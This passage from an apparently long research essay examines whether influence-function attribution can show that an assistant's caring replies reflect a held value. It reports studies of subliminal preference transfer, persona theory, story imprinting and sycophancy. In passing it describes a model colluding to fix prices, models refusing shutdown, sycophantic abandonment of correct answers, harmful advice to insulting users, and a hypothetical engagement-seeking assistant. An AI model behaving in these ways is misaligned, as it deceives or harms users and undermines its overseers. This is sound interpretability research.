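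EK-FAC worked best when it ranked single tokens, with differences between 0.25 and 1.30. When the animal was dogs, the top tenth of the tokens had the same effect on a Qwen model as the whole dataset. Results for elephants in the same model were much weaker, and the researchers found no consistent explanation. EK-FAC was less reliable when it ranked whole sequences, and its difference was indistinguishable from zero for three combinations of model and animal. The gradient-similarity methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

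The better results for tokens suggest that the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many examples, and that averaging over a whole example hides it. Most studies of assistants' answers rank whole documents, so they are poorly suited to finding such a signal. The sign of the scores was also unreliable in some settings, where training on tokens scored as discouraging the preference instilled it about as well as training on tokens scored as encouraging it.

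The method that usually worked best for Weckbecker and colleagues selects the tokens at which teachers with different favorite animals would have written different numbers. It doesn't use influence scores, but it requires a set of alternative teachers, which an investigator who doesn't know where the data came from wouldn't have.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, provide a cleaner case because their numbers were random rather than generated by a teacher model. They still used influence scores to find numbers that pushed a model toward or away from naming a particular animal, and confirmed the effect by retraining. These numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that varied only in random starting point and data order. Any theme a reader found in the top-ranked numbers would be imaginary, because the numbers were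 random.

In all these tests, the researchers knew which preference to ask about, which investigators ordinarily don't. An attribution method needs a query, so it can trace only behavior that someone has noticed or suspected. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, avoid the need for a query by searching for a written instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the instruction they recovered named the teacher's favorite animal. A language model that read examples from the data and proposed instructions by trial and error never named it. The method suits this case well because a short instruction had produced the numbers. There may be no such instruction behind a value that an assistant absorbed from millions of documents by different writers.

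## What attribution can say about a caring answer

Getting from an influence ranking to a conclusion about an assistant's values takes four claims:

1. The documents that most influenced a caring answer share its theme.
2. The model therefore generalized through a concept, such as another person's welfare.
3. That concept governs what the assistant does.
4. The assistant therefore holds the value.

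Any of these could be true without the next one being true.

### Whether anyone has traced a caring answer

No published study seems to have traced a whole warm or protective reply to the training documents behind it. In the 2023 study, the largest model's refusals to be shut down and to trade harm for helpfulness were traced partly to documents on related themes, but neither answer was meant to comfort someone. The attempt to remove "Your feelings are valid" from an Olmo model targeted only that stock phrase.

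Refusals of harmful requests are the closest published case to a protective answer. Habibi and colleagues looked for the training example that contributed most to the link between refusal and one internal feature, labeled as requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. They found the prompt "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English", paired with a refusal. Both kinds of request could invite stereotypes. But many people would ask the English question innocently, so the model may have learned to refuse whenever a prompt hints at someone's background, whether or not anyone needs protection.

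A caring reply could also match its sources in structure. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) sorted the parts of empathic replies into tactics, according to what they do for the reader. One simple template of these tactics fit 83 to 90 percent of language models' replies, and 60 to 83 percent in a held-out sample. A customer-service email in the training data that follows the same template could therefore influence a reply to a lonely user. The match would count as abstract generalization even though the email has nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

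### Imitation at a high level of abstraction

Grosse and colleagues make the fullest argument about what thematic sources imply when they discuss why an assistant would talk like a misaligned AI. They consider a range of explanations. At one extreme, the model may stitch phrases together without regard to meaning. At the other, it may simulate a character in great psychological detail or plan how to reach the character's goals. Between these, it may have learned how certain kinds of characters tend to behave without learning why.

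The researchers favor imitation over planning as the explanation for the answers. The largest model's most influential training passages matched the answers in theme but contained no near-copies of their sentences, so the imitation seemed to happen at a high level of abstraction. The researchers also saw no passages about complex plans, which they would expect if planning had produced the answers. They argue that imitation already explains the answers, so by Occam's razor there is no reason to assume planning as well.

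They call this weak evidence and concede that a model could learn planning from so many passages that none stands out. Suppose one science-fiction scene scores 0.1 and 100,000 other passages score 0.0001 each. Together, the others would add 10 to the answer's log-probability, a hundred times as much as the scene, but none would appear in the top ten. A concept of welfare learned from many novels could be just as hard to detect.

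The appeal to Occam's razor is also weaker than it looks, because a model that already represents people's feelings and plans in order to predict novels needs no extra machinery to use those representations in a reply. The researchers considered sophisticated planning implausible, but their view was about the models of 2023. Marks and colleagues describe a later simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices.

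Abstract imitation is compatible with having a concept. To continue a scene in which a nurse notices a patient's fear, a model has to represent the fear and what would ease it. It needs much the same understanding to write a swindler who befriends a lonely widow. If attribution linked a caring answer to a list of caring scenes, that would therefore support the claim that the model has a concept of welfare, but it would not show whether the assistant holds the value or is a character the model plays well.

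### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues develop the idea that the model plays a character in their persona selection model, published in February 2026. In this theory, the model can write many characters, or personas, and the traits of one of them, the Assistant, explain most of what users see. The theory predicts that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

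This explains why training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, and why the effect disappears when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, since complying then shows only that the character follows instructions. In another cited experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had never seen a demonstration.

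Two studies of model internals fit the theory. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers could detect emotion from the activations of pretrained models as well as from those of instruction-tuned ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Both results suggest that post-training uses representations that already exist. But recognizing sadness in a text is very different from responding well to a sad person.

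If the theory is right, a caring reply is the model's prediction of what a kind and helpful character would say to this user. Attribution should then rank scenes with such characters highly, but they should also rank highly if the assistant holds caring as a value. A warm tone doesn't help distinguish these explanations either, because Anthropic directly trains Claude to respond warmly, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge in a short version of the post.

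One reader of the post by Marks and colleagues objected on LessWrong that the theory's supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed harmless after training on it would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A coauthor of the post replied that the training examples looked egregious or malicious. He also pointed to a model that answered as if it were the nineteenth century after learning outdated bird names, and the critic admitted that this was harder to explain away. The critic also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which still seems fair.

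*role playing vs self modelling* argues that the Assistant differs from other characters because the role fits what the model actually encounters. A model playing John F. Kennedy would soon meet coding problems and a Python interpreter, which make sense for an AI assistant but not for Kennedy. Training should therefore favor accurate beliefs about being an AI. It's less clear that training favors care in the same way, because a reply can please the user whether or not the assistant's concern extends beyond the conversation.

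*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true but doubts that a good persona would survive heavy reinforcement learning. The pretraining data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI, so the model would have to extrapolate the character, and it might not do so as a person would. One reader replied that traits strengthened throughout training would probably persist. Because this is unsettled, an attribution ranking made before heavy reinforcement learning may soon be out of date.

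Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the theory explains. They describe a possible assistant that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch between personas according to what works. The system as a whole would pursue engagement even though none of its personas wanted it. Such an assistant could give a lonely user a caring reply because care kept that user talking, and caring scenes could still top the influence ranking.

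### Which characters the assistant learns from

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested how stories about people change an assistant by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. When none of the stories contained harmful advice, the rate with insulting users was 0.9 percent. Surface matching is a poor explanation, because the insults and the harmful advice were worded differently in each story and the test topics were new.

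The researchers then trained a Kimi model on stories about polite and dismissive helpers. In one dataset, polite helpers started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive helpers started talking about crows. A second dataset swapped the animals. The assistant picked up the polite helpers' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive helpers' in about 10 percent. But when a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it mostly showed the dismissive helpers' habit. The model had learned both habits and associated each with a type of character.

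The researchers suggest that their results may conflict with the persona selection model because the stories contain no AIs. The results may also conflict with it because, in training, the assistant only wrote stories that users had requested, which should reveal as little about its character as writing insecure code on request. But Marks and his coauthors expect the Assistant to draw on human characters, so the theory could probably accommodate the results.

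The experiment matters for care because a concept of welfare wouldn't depend on who is being kind. If care behaves like the talk of bees, the story in which a polite neighbor helps the widower would influence a polite assistant more than one in which a sarcastic brother looks after him just as well.

### Why a source in pretraining doesn't explain the choice

A pretrained model can continue a lonely person's message with comfort, mockery or an advertisement, and influence scores computed on it can't explain why the finished assistant offers comfort. Grosse and colleagues consider fine-tuning harder to analyze because many parameter settings fit the small fine-tuning dataset. What the model learned in pretraining affects which of these settings it reaches, and current influence methods don't account for this.

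Different parts of an apparently single trait, such as sycophancy, can come from different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In some prompts they inserted a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and in others they objected after the model had answered.

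They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how much the claim moved it. If a is the model's own answer and x is the suggested one, then

lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the user's suggested answer 0.1, a lead of 2.08 in log probability. After the user's claim, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. The lead has fallen by 1.57 to 0.51, but the model's answer stays the same. The same drop would change the answer of a model that started at 0.4 and 0.3, because its lead was only 0.29. A model can therefore change its answer less often without giving the user's claim any less weight.

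Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. These models also ranked the sources of claims much as their post-trained versions did, for example giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers checked ten such comparisons for each lineage and dataset, and in 196 of 200 cases the pretrained and post-trained models gave more weight to the same source.

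The tendency to give in to an objection mostly appeared after post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models generally abandoned at most 20 percent of their correct answers, even those given with low confidence. Released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and 6 to 52 percent of their most confident ones. When the user objected by naming another answer, post-trained models switched to it 61 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the user made the same claim before asking the question. The main tests covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers read only the letter of each answer, so longer conversations could give different results.

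Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, got a different result when they used four increasingly forceful rebuttals and let the models answer freely. Pretrained models gave up correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time, more often than they did after supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model may treat the reasons and citations in the forceful rebuttals as evidence, which a bare objection doesn't provide. The training stage at which sycophancy seems to begin therefore depends partly on how researchers test for it.

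Their results on social sycophancy are more relevant to a caring reply. Social sycophancy here covers emotional validation, indirect advice and accepting the user's framing of a problem. The table shows the average percentage of replies with these features.

| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
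| OLMo 3, 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Emotional validation rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning in all three models, while acceptance of the user's framing was already common after pretraining. Yang and colleagues scored the training data along an internal direction for sycophancy, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that such scores don't establish a cause. The high-scoring texts often contained words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track cheerfulness. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and preference training may have shaped those models.

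In OpenAI's sample reply, the thanks to the user resembles the validation that fine-tuning strengthens. The encouragement to seek out other people goes slightly against what the user said they like, and a purely sycophantic assistant would probably leave it out. These two parts may well come from different training stages. If so, no single ranking of training examples would explain the whole reply.

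A test of a pretrained model's answers can also miss most of the effect of its training text. Minder and colleagues trained a model on comments about a constitution. At the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1 percent on questions about that constitution and an ordinary model scored 49.3 percent, which wasn't a significant difference. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

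A caring answer may also not depend on a single concept. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) divided empathic replies into emotional reactions, interpretations of the user's feelings and questions that explore them, and found that models represent empathy along several directions rather than as one controllable trait. A training document could therefore make an assistant express more sympathy without making it more likely to ask what is wrong.

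### Whether the assistant holds the value

Before saying that an assistant holds a value, we would at least want it to act on that value when familiar phrases don't fit and when doing so might displease the user. Warm wording isn't enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that it can come with less accurate answers.

An assistant's stated preferences are not enough either. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the helper in each story gave good advice on spreadsheets or good emotional support, and only the helper's body language, such as fingers pausing over a keyboard, suggested which they enjoyed. The original Kimi model chose an emotional-support task over a spreadsheet task 64 percent of the time. After training on stories whose helpers seemed to dislike spreadsheets and enjoy giving support, it did so 84 percent of the time. With the opposite body language, the figure was 34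 percent. An assistant can thus come to prefer giving emotional support because of the characters' body language, even though the support is equally good in both sets of stories.

One can also check whether a value affects only the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would write code to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

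So the preference affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The underlying model may have acquired the preference itself, or the character's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. We couldn't tell which from an influence ranking, because documents about refusing to harm people could rank highly in either case.

### An illustrative four-way test

The following illustrative design, which nobody has run, extends the method Grosse and colleagues used for the Astrobia sentences. Scoring new passages takes little compute once the calculation for a query is done.

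The queries would be caring replies to users with different problems. For each one, the researcher would subtract the score for an indifferent reply of the same length and layout. The documents would come in four sets.

| | Shares the reply's wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same theme** | An advice column tells a widow she deserves connection with others | A neighbor persuades a widower to come to dinner |
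| **Different theme** | A phone company tells customers they deserve connection with others | Instructions for repotting a fern |

Each set would contain a few hundred documents, matched for length and format, with the situation always coming before the response. The same writer should produce all four sets, and it shouldn't be a copy of the tested model, to avoid subliminal learning.

Let B be the average score of documents that share both theme and wording, T the average for theme only, W for wording only and N for neither. Then

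theme effect = (B + T)/2 − (W + N)/2

wording effect = (B + W)/2 − (T + N)/2

interaction = B − T − W + N

The scores in this table are invented to show three possible outcomes.

| Account favored | B | T | W | N | Theme effect | Wording effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly abstract generalization | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mostly surface matching | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
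| Theme matters only with familiar wording | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The last row is the easiest to misread. The story about the widower has no more influence than the text about the fern, even though theme and wording seem to contribute equally. An ordinary influence list would be full of documents about caring for people, which would look like good evidence for a concept.

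Two more sets of stories would check for problems that the four-way comparison misses. In one, the neighbor tells the widower to pull himself together. If those stories scored as highly as the kind ones, the ranking would reflect the topic rather than the attitude. In the other, the person who helps is sarcastic or rude, which would test whether a story's influence depends on the helper resembling the assistant.

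The researcher would then fine-tune separate copies of the model on each set and test them on new situations where none of the repeated phrases fit. If the theme-only stories made replies more caring, that would favor the abstract account. If only the documents with shared wording had an effect, and only where their phrases fit, that would favor surface matching. The model might also write kinder stories without giving kinder replies, which would mean that the model had learned the concept but the assistant's replies didn't depend on it. If the improvement disappeared whenever a system prompt assigned another role, the care would be specific to a character the model was playing. If the retraining results contradicted the influence scores, the researcher should give the retraining results more weight.

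It would be better to have people judge the replies than to rely on an automatic warmth score. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tried such a score on a few handwritten replies, and all scored between 0.09 and 0.19, with the longest empathetic reply scoring lowest. People could instead rate what each reply does, such as whether it asks about the user's situation or encourages contact with others.

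The experiment needn't take many runs. If the share of caring replies varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, then with eight runs per set, a 5-point difference between sets would be twice its standard error, and the four main sets would need 32 runs in total. To find out which documents the model originally learned to comfort people from, researchers would have to remove the candidate documents from pretraining, as *Under the Influence* did for grammar.
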